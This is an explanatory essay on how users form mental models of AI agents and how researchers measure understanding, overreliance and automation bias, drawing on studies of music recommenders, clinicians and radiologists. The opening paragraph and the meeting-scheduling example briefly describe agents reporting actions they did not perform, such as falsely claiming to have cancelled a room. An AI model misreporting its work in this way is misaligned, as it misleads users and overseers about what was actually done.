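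A user can also ask the agent what it can do, but the answer is generated like the rest of its output and may describe how such products usually work rather than how this one is set up. Agents sometimes report work they did not do, and they can be just as wrong about their own abilities.

### Why agents are harder to learn than fixed software

The calculator users Norman studied could have learned what the CLEAR key did in an hour of testing, because the same keys gave the same result on the same machine. An agent's output varies even when the request is the same, so its users learn much less from such tests.

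Suppose an agent completes a certain kind of task 70% of the time, however the user phrases the request. The user tries a short prompt on one task and a long prompt on another just like it.

| Short prompt | Long prompt | Chance | What she may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 49% | Either will do |
| Fails | Succeeds | 21% | Detail is essential |
| Succeeds | Fails | 21% | Detail confuses the agent |
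| Fails | Fails | 9% | The agent can't do this |

About half of all users would reach the first conclusion, the only one close to the truth. Roughly one in five would become convinced that detail is essential, and as many would believe the reverse, each from real experience. Users would need many more trials to find out that the wording made no difference, and few people plan the same holiday that often.

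Chance may be one reason people disagree so much about these systems. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that users of information-seeking dialogue systems held various conflicting mental models, and that the validity of a user's model directly affected how well their interactions went.

When an AI agent is updated, nothing shows users which of their beliefs about it are out of date. For example, OpenAI has integrated Operator into its ChatGPT agent, so even the people who eventually understood Operator's "Take Over" button now have a different product to learn.

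Much of an agent's work also happens out of the user's sight or in a form she can't follow. Manus surprised one participant by writing her slides in HTML, the code used for web pages. When Operator did something similar, another participant felt left out and doubted it would work. Both could watch the agent's screen, but a person who can't read code learns very little from watching an agent write it.

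### The programmer and the ignored file

These difficulties can combine, as when a programmer believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore. Sanchez and colleagues give this example in one sentence, and the details that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose a programmer keeps the password to his company's database in a file called .env, and has listed that file in .gitignore for years without trouble. When he starts using a coding agent, he assumes that .gitignore will keep the agent from reading the file. The assumption is understandable, because programmers use .gitignore partly to keep passwords out of code they publish. But .gitignore is an instruction to Git. The file is still on his disk, and any program with permission to read the folder can open it.

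A new user asks an agent to find out why his program cannot connect to the database. The agent opens .env because it contains the connection settings, including the password. The language model must receive the text to use those settings, so if it runs on another company's servers, the password has now left his computer. The agent finds and corrects a mistyped address, the program works, and as far as he can see, the request was a complete success.

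He may even find evidence for his belief. Some search tools, such as ripgrep, skip files listed in .gitignore by default. If the agent searches the project with ripgrep, .env will not appear in the results, and he may conclude that the agent cannot read it. The agent can still open the file with a different command.

The belief then guides his other decisions. He does not change the password because he does not know that it has gone to an outside company. He puts a customer list in another ignored file because he thinks it is safe there. If he gets an approval prompt for the agent to read the project folder, he approves it at once. The trace may well show that the agent opened .env, but he has no reason to check.

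In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about chatbots and the services connected to them. They also found that people with simpler mental models tended to trust the systems more and worry less about privacy. The interviews cannot show whether the simpler models came first, because people who aren't worried about privacy have little reason to find out where their data goes.

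If a programmer wrongly believes that an agent won't open ignored files without permission, its developer can either correct the belief or make the agent behave that way. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* offers some support for the second approach. It found that adapting a dialogue system's behaviour to fit users' mental models helped them complete tasks more efficiently and more often, even though the system did not announce the change.

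Understanding an agent is harder when users want different things from the same words. One programmer wants the agent to stay out of .env, while another has asked it to fix a setting that exists only in that file. A traveller who types "Find me flights to Lisbon" may want a list of flights or may expect the agent to book the whole holiday.

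## How to measure whether a user understands an AI correctly

Researchers cannot see a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say, draw, predict and do. If asked, the programmer with the ignored .env file would probably say he understood his coding agent. Asking him whether the agent can open .env would reveal his mistake, but only a researcher who already suspected the mistake would think to ask.

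### A test for users of a music recommender

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) scored users' understanding numerically in *Tell Me More?*. They built AuPair, an internet radio service that plays artists similar to one the listener names and adjusts to feedback such as "too mellow". Sixty-two people, only one of whom knew any computer science, used it for five days. Everyone began with a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and about half, chosen at random, spent another 15 minutes learning how AuPair worked internally, including how it determines that two artists are similar.

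The test had six questions. Each gave a goal, such as getting more music by artists similar to The Beatles, and four actions from which to pick the best. Participants also reported how many of the four they had been able to rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4. A right answer counted as +1 and a wrong one as −1, so that

soundness = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence).

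Scores run from −24 to +24. Someone who guesses every answer with the lowest confidence averages −3, because three guesses in four are wrong, while someone who is certain of six wrong answers gets −24. It makes sense to penalize a confident mistake more than ignorance, since the programmer's confidence stops him from changing his password. But quite different people can get the same total. Four hesitant right answers and two confident wrong ones can add up to zero, and so can three right and three wrong answers given with equal confidence. Kulesza and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the confidence values and got nearly identical results.

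People who had been taught how AuPair worked scored higher than those who had not, both straight after the tutorial and five days later. Neither group's average score changed significantly in between, so people without the extra teaching learned little from using the system. Their average confidence in their account of the system still rose from 4.5 out of 7 on the first day to 5.25 on the last, about the same as the other group's. AuPair did not explain its choices, and people might learn more from a system that does.

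The link between understanding and results was weaker. No playlist is objectively correct, so the researchers asked participants how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. Participants' soundness scores at the end of the study predicted neither answer. But those whose scores rose most found the effort more worthwhile, although improvement explained only about 7% of the variation in answers to that question.

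Kulesza and colleagues think that better understanding helped these people steer the station, but steering it may equally have taught them how it worked. The researchers doubt this because improvement correlated with more adjustments only in the group with the extra teaching (0.39, against 0.01 in the other group). With about 30 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

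### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, measured understanding in two ways and got conflicting results. Their agent had learned a simple tank game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with points as the reward). At each of 14 decisions, it had to attack one of the objects on a map. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, clicked on the object they expected it to attack and then saw what it did.

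One group saw only the agent's moves. Another also saw heat maps of the features that most affected the agent's calculations, and a third saw bar charts of the points it expected from each option. The last group saw both kinds of explanation. At the end, everyone wrote a description of how the agent chose its targets. The researchers marked the descriptions against four main ideas, including that the agent tries to maximise its score and that it attacks enemies rather than friends.

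People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw none. Yet at three of the 14 decisions, they made the worst predictions of the four groups, and the people without explanations made the best. At one of these decisions, a participant with no explanation correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, but thought it would do so because that enemy's health was lowest. This rule was wrong, since the agent prefers large, healthy targets according to the marking scheme. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, which objects were enemies and how healthy they were, and chose the wrong target.

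The results also depended heavily on the situation. Nearly everyone predicted one move correctly because the map contained only one enemy. On another move, 77% predicted wrongly because the agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city. An average over all 14 decisions would have hidden most of this variation.

A prediction test is therefore most useful when correct and incorrect mental models lead to different answers. A researcher learns very little by asking the programmer whether his agent will open a file he has just named, and much more by asking which files the agent will open to fix the database connection.

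### Knowing where an AI fails

A user can know little about how an AI works and still know when to distrust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of knowledge in *Beyond Accuracy*, using the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong.

They had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button to get the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is wrong, accepting pays off on average when

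(1 − *p*) × 4 > *p* × 16,

which means when *p* is below 20%. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so the only way to do well was to learn where Marvin failed.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker learned to reject small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. On average, workers came closer to the best strategy as they played. They did worse when Marvin's errors followed two rules instead of one, or when each object had more features.

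Unpredictable errors were the hardest to learn. In the most difficult version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. The share of workers choosing the better option stayed close to half. The payments may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's answer about an object that did not fit the rule was now worth only one cent on average, so workers had little to gain from learning to do it.

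The game probably makes learning look easier than it is with an AI agent. Workers found out after every round whether they had been right, while a user whose email was never sent may not find out for days. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, which may have removed some who tried and failed.

### What each method assumes

These experiments all used structured tests, but many researchers ask people to talk or draw instead. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of how people understand AI systems. Some studies evaluated people's understanding of a particular system, while others collected popular beliefs about a class of systems. The reviewers found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of the research community than on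 any theory of mental models.

Results from different methods are hard to compare because each makes different assumptions about what a mental model is.

| Method | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | People can put their understanding into words | Habits they never think about, and ideas they make up on the spot to answer the question |
| Think-aloud | People can report their thoughts without changing how they work | Anything too quick or routine to mention; talking may also make them more careful |
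| Drawing | Understanding has parts and connections that fit on paper | Timing and conditions, such as "it asks me first, unless I've already said yes" |
| Comprehension questions | The researcher knows the right answers and the likely mistakes | Mistakes nobody thought to ask about |
| Prediction test | Someone who understands a system can predict what it will do | Right predictions made for wrong reasons |

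A drawing could reveal the programmer's mistake without any hint from the researcher. If he sketched his computer, the agent and the company that runs the language model, with an arrow for everything that travels between them, he would leave out the contents of .env. A researcher who saw this omission in several drawings could write a prediction question to find out how common the mistake is.

Comprehension questions and prediction tests are harder to write for an AI agent than for AuPair. Because an agent's behaviour varies, a question such as "Will it ask before sending?" may have no single right answer. In a fairer test, the user estimates how many times in ten attempts the agent would ask first, and the estimate is compared with ten real attempts.

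### Overreliance and underreliance as rates

Someone can understand an AI well and still accept its mistakes at the end of a long afternoon. To measure this, researchers look at decisions. Overreliance and underreliance can each be written as a conditional probability:

overreliance = P(accept | AI wrong)

underreliance = P(reject | AI right)

The vertical bar means "given that". The students in Skitka's study followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, which is an overreliance rate. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. A careless user of an excellent AI will accept few wrong outputs because the AI produces few.

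The two rates have to be read together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses Schemmer and colleagues' definition, under which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A user who rejects all of an AI's advice has no overreliance, but she does not meet this definition.

Suppose two bookkeepers, Ana and Ben, each review a set of 100 invoice entries prepared by an AI, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

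| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right entries accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong entries accepted (of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| Share of all entries accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Overreliance | 20% | 80% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 2.49 | 0 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The acceptance rate alone would not show a manager that Ana and Ben work differently. Ana catches 16 of the 20 errors. Ben accepts four entries in five whether they are right or wrong, which is no better than choosing at random.

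The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer rather than the other. Let *H* be the share of wrong entries that a person rejects and *F* the share of right entries that she rejects. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. Then

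*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

For Ana, *H* is 80% and *F* is 5%, so *d′* is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49. For Ben, both are 20%, so *d′* is zero. A positive *c* means the person leans towards accepting.

The distinction matters when a company tries to reduce overreliance. Suppose a stern warning about AI errors leads Ben to reject half of all entries, though he still can't tell which are wrong. The warning has changed only his criterion, and his *d′* is still zero. His overreliance falls from 80% to 50%, but his underreliance rises from 20% to 50% and his correct decisions fall from 68 to 50, so measuring overreliance alone would make the warning look effective.

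An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise because people accept more advice, if the advice is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

The best value of *c* depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. These factors also affect whether a check is worthwhile. A higher *d′* is better whatever the stakes, but a user may have to spend more time checking to achieve it.

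These measures need many wrong outputs. With only 20, Ana's 80% detection rate has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. If she had caught all 20, *z*(*H*) would be infinite, and researchers would have to adjust the figures slightly to calculate *d′*. The standard formula also assumes that the evidence for right and wrong entries varies by the same amount, which may not hold for invoices.

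### Comparing first and final answers

*Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that people can score well on measures that count only how often they follow correct advice and ignore incorrect advice, even if the AI had no effect on them. For example, Ana might have worked out every entry herself and accepted the AI's entries that matched hers.

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by having people answer before and after they see the AI's advice. Their measures use only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both. The names below are those in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), and the counts are for an invented user who makes 100 decisions.

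| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance | 4 |

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives formulas for two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's advice when her first answer is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which she keeps her first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong.

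RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance) = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

A perfect user would score 100% on both relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Keeping the two measures separate is useful because one can change without the other. In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

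*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a simpler measure called the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes her answer to match the AI's. The invented user switched in 19 of her 30 disagreements, or 63%. This figure includes four switches from a right answer to a wrong one, so it measures how often she switched to the AI's answer but not whether switching helped.

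RAIR and RSR exclude the other 70 decisions. If her first answer, the advice and her final answer were all wrong, that would be overreliance under the usual definition, but neither formula would count it.

Asking people for their own answer first is also a form of cognitive forcing, so they may think harder in these experiments than they would at work. Asking for a first answer is often impossible with an AI agent, because users would have to do the whole task themselves, such as planning a holiday, before asking the agent to do it.

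### Measuring influence on clinicians

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison of first and final answers and applied its measures to four medical studies. It reports more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, although the groups it lists add up to 314.

Their influence index measures how much closer a person moves to the AI after seeing its advice:

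influence index = agreement(final answer, AI) − agreement(first answer, AI)

Both agreement scores correct for matches that would happen by chance. An index of zero means the advice did not increase people's agreement with the AI.

A separate measure, appropriate influence, concerns whether people respond well to the advice. Let *R* be the share of decisions showing appropriate reliance, and *E* the share expected if the person's decisions and the AI's were unrelated. Then

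appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − *R*) ÷ (1 − *E*)

This is 1 for perfect reliance, zero for reliance no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with AI | Influence index | Appropriate influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 0.18 | 0.04 |
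| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 0.00 | −0.59 |

The knee study shows why agreement is misleading. The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time, yet its influence on them was zero. They were right about 79% of the scans before seeing any advice, and the simulated AI was right about 80%. If both only had to say whether there was a lesion, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 67% of scans even if the radiologists never saw the advice. Radiologists whose first answer was wrong also tended to keep it when the AI's advice was correct, which Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring bias.

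The negative scores for appropriate influence need more caution. When a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the measure counts this as appropriate reliance only if the clinician becomes more confident. A radiologist who is already certain cannot become more confident, so their correct answer does not count. The formula for *E* also assumes that confidence always rises or falls, with equal probability, but in practice it may often stay the same. The score of −0.59 may therefore reflect unchanged confidence as much as poor use of advice. The X-ray figures are also imprecise because they come from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

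### Testing whether users know an action's status

None of these measures shows whether a user knows what an agent has already done. Ana knows whether she has accepted or rejected an entry. But the user who asked an agent to move her Thursday meeting could judge every suggestion correctly and still close the window thinking a message had been sent when it hadn't.

A test of whether users understand an AI correctly could follow Mica Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Researchers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask the operator about the current situation. They then compare the answers with the simulator's data.

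A researcher could do the same with an AI agent by pausing or ending a session and asking the user to mark each action as proposed, pending, done or not done. The following illustration does not come from a published study.

| Action | Status in the log | User's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the meeting to Friday at ten | Done | Done | Correct |
| Email the four people invited | Pending | Done | Wrong: believes it has happened |
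| Book a larger room | Proposed | Proposed | Correct |
| Cancel Thursday's room | Not done (the booking system returned an error) | Done | Wrong: believes it has happened |
| Add a video link to the invitation | Done | Proposed | Wrong: believes it hasn't happened |

She gets two of the five actions right. She thinks two others were done, but nobody has heard about the new time and someone is still paying for an empty room. She also thinks the video link has not been added when it has, so she might add a second one. The researcher should count these two kinds of mistake separately because their consequences differ.

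The answer choices don't include "claimed" because the question is about what actually happened. Suppose the agent reports in its summary that it cancelled Thursday's room, but it didn't. The correct answer is still "not done", and a wrong answer shows that the user believed the false claim. The researcher must therefore score answers against what the tools returned, or preferably the calendar itself, and never against the agent's summary.

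The session should include enough actions of each status, because if most were done, a user who marked everything "done" would score well without knowing anything. A "don't know" option would separate users who are unsure, and may check, from those who are confidently wrong. The researcher can blank the screen to test what the user has taken in, or leave it visible to test whether she can find the answer in the interface. Designers probably need both versions, because people check on agents while doing other things.

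Pausing repeatedly to question users would teach them to watch the status of every action, which they may not do at home. Asking once, at the end, avoids this but misses confusion that cleared up along the way. The researcher could also ask what will happen if the user closes the window now. Someone who understands that an email is pending should say it will stay unsent.

### Why questionnaires cannot replace these tests

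Asking people whether they trust or understand an AI is much easier than staging errors and reading logs, but their answers are only loosely related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their questionnaire scores explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people followed the right advice, because relying heavily on a reliable system can be appropriate.

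Trust ratings can also miss real improvements. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular kinds of cases, including where it tends to fail. The descriptions could help people and the AI perform better together, but they had no significant effect on how trustworthy or helpful people found the AI.

Confidence is also a poor substitute for measuring understanding, since it rose among AuPair's listeners while their understanding stayed the same. Satisfaction has a similar weakness, as the generous ratings from first-time users of Manus and Operator showed. A user may be satisfied because she wrongly believes her message was sent.

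Questionnaires are still the right tool for measuring what only the user can report. Anderson and colleagues used one to ask how mentally demanding their explanations were. The bar charts helped people describe the agent but took significantly more effort to use.

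## Doctors and lay users who received wrong AI advice

When an AI is usually right, researchers have few chances to see how people respond to its mistakes. So researchers often write the mistakes themselves or choose questions they expect the AI to get wrong.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested whether doctors who had been taught about AI would catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their randomized trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

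Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) and conventional reference sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They assessed the diagnoses each doctor listed, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the next steps the doctor proposed.

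| Average score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the averages. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, a reasonable alternative diagnosis earned half marks, so the second row is not simply the share of correct diagnoses.

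The effect of reading a planted error was probably larger than 14 points. If the scores cover all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors.

The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course and untrained doctors might have done worse. It also cannot show whether partly wrong advice is worse than no advice, because no group worked without ChatGPT. In a follow-up trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested nudges as a possible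 remedy.

### Experience and mammograms

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

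| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital could not have told from those cases which radiologists could work without the system. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists typically rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two, beliefs that would give them good reason to defer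 to the system.

Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway, so the wrong suggestions may have caused only part of the drop.

A British study published in 2026 included the missing comparison with unaided reading. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they first read the cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers did not have to plant errors because they could use cases the tool got wrong.

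In the 14 cancer cases that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These were omission errors, since the readers had found many of the same cancers when working alone. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on these cases with AI, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. Detection fell much more than fixations did, which may mean that some readers looked at a cancer without taking it in, as Parasuraman and Manzey had described.

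The tool also marked suspicious areas on 14 normal mammograms. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these when they saw the AI's false alarms and 21% when they read without AI. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with AI. The tool had displayed three prompts on it, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The readers may have found such low scores reassuring. They may also have become more cautious about raising alarms the second time, which cannot be ruled out because everyone read without AI first.

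### Film questions that an AI gets wrong

The doctors and radiologists were expected to reach a decision in every case. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied people who were free not to answer. In five online experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, whose name they never saw.

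The researchers chose visual details so minor that people have written little about them online. Language models learn largely from online text, so they are likely to invent answers to questions about them, and Step 3.5 Flash got almost all of these questions wrong. From the second experiment on, participants saw one of three recorded answers to each question. For the uniform, the three answers were "blue", "yellow", and "white with dark blue trim", while the correct answer is white and red.

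The paper's most striking figures come from different experiments, so they do not describe a single group of people.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", or no real answer | 44% | 3% | Study 1b |
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | Studies 2 to 4 combined, no money at stake |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | Study 2, no money at stake |

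In Study 2, where participants also rated their confidence, only 17% of the responses without AI were "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking about confidence encouraged people to guess.

The fall in correct answers depends heavily on the choice of questions. Of the 18 recorded AI answers, one matches the answer key (a green turtle) and another partly matches it (a white uniform with dark blue trim, where the key accepts "white"). Someone who always copied the AI would average about 6% or 11% correct, depending on whether the researchers accepted the second answer, and the participants with AI got 9%.

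A better model could have reversed the result. Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the six questions. All three failed the hardest one, about the car a character drives, but they were often right about the others. People who copied those answers would probably have scored higher than the 27.5% that participants scored alone. Marcoccia and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are.

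In the experiments, participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, which is good evidence that the advice replaced some correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot have been sensible delegation. This is less convincing, because participants didn't know the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. In some conditions, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and "I don't know" earned nothing, so answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, participants with both AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If we treat that as a probability, they expected to gain almost 5 cents per answer. Answering made sense given what they believed, but they were mistaken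 about where the AI fails.

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In Study 2, they asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, but they still rarely answered "I don't know". Letting people choose whether to ask for advice made little difference. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, and "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

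### Familiarity with AI

If wrong beliefs about AI lead people to follow bad advice, those who know more about AI might do better. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined this in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

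Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz and questions about experience and exposure. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people with more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

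These percentages include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the most knowledgeable group may have been better at spotting errors or may have ignored more good advice. Respondents got an average of only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing between two options, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. The most knowledgeable group was also small, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

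In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later measured separately how often people followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. They concluded that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggested that military education and exposure to AI may help.

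The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public sample. People who can see that a recommendation is wrong can reject it without knowing anything about AI, so the difference may be due as much to skill at the task as to any understanding of algorithms.

### Harm from errors and the net effect

Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when an AI is wrong. Whether people are better off using it also depends on how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *B* the average gain in accuracy when it is right, and *H* the average loss when it is wrong. Then

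net gain = (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*.

In the British mammography study, *H* was about 32 points for cancers that the AI missed. Suppose that readers find 5 points more of the cancers the AI marks, a figure invented for this example.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Net change in cancers found |
|---|---|
| 5% | +3.2 points |
| 10% | +1.3 points |
| 14% | About zero |
| 35% | −8.0 points |

The last row matches the study's test set, in which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. If the same readers responded to each error in the same way, an AI that missed 5% of cancers would still do more good than harm.

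*H* may change with *p*. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues in 12 of 40. Doctors using a system that is wrong once in 100 cases may therefore miss a larger share of its errors than doctors did in these experiments. But doctors in an experiment know that no patient will suffer, so they may take more care at work.

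Studies that let an AI make its own mix of right and wrong suggestions give a better estimate of the net effect of its advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings by pathologists using AI. In 9.1% of them, the pathologist changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and in 0.6% the reading became less accurate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model.

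A favourable average can still hide serious harm, because one missed cancer may matter more than several corrections to minor details of a diagnosis.

### Good advice that people ignore

When those 46 physicians' own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 34% of the time if they saw no supporting source among its citations, but 77% of the time if they judged that at least one source supported its answer. Support also made wrong advice more persuasive. When the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if they saw no source supporting the AI's answer, but 35% of the time if they saw one. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because they already agreed with the answer.

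Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. This may be partly because some doctors dismissed correct suggestions, while others wrote prompts that drew less useful answers.

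*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. But the doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

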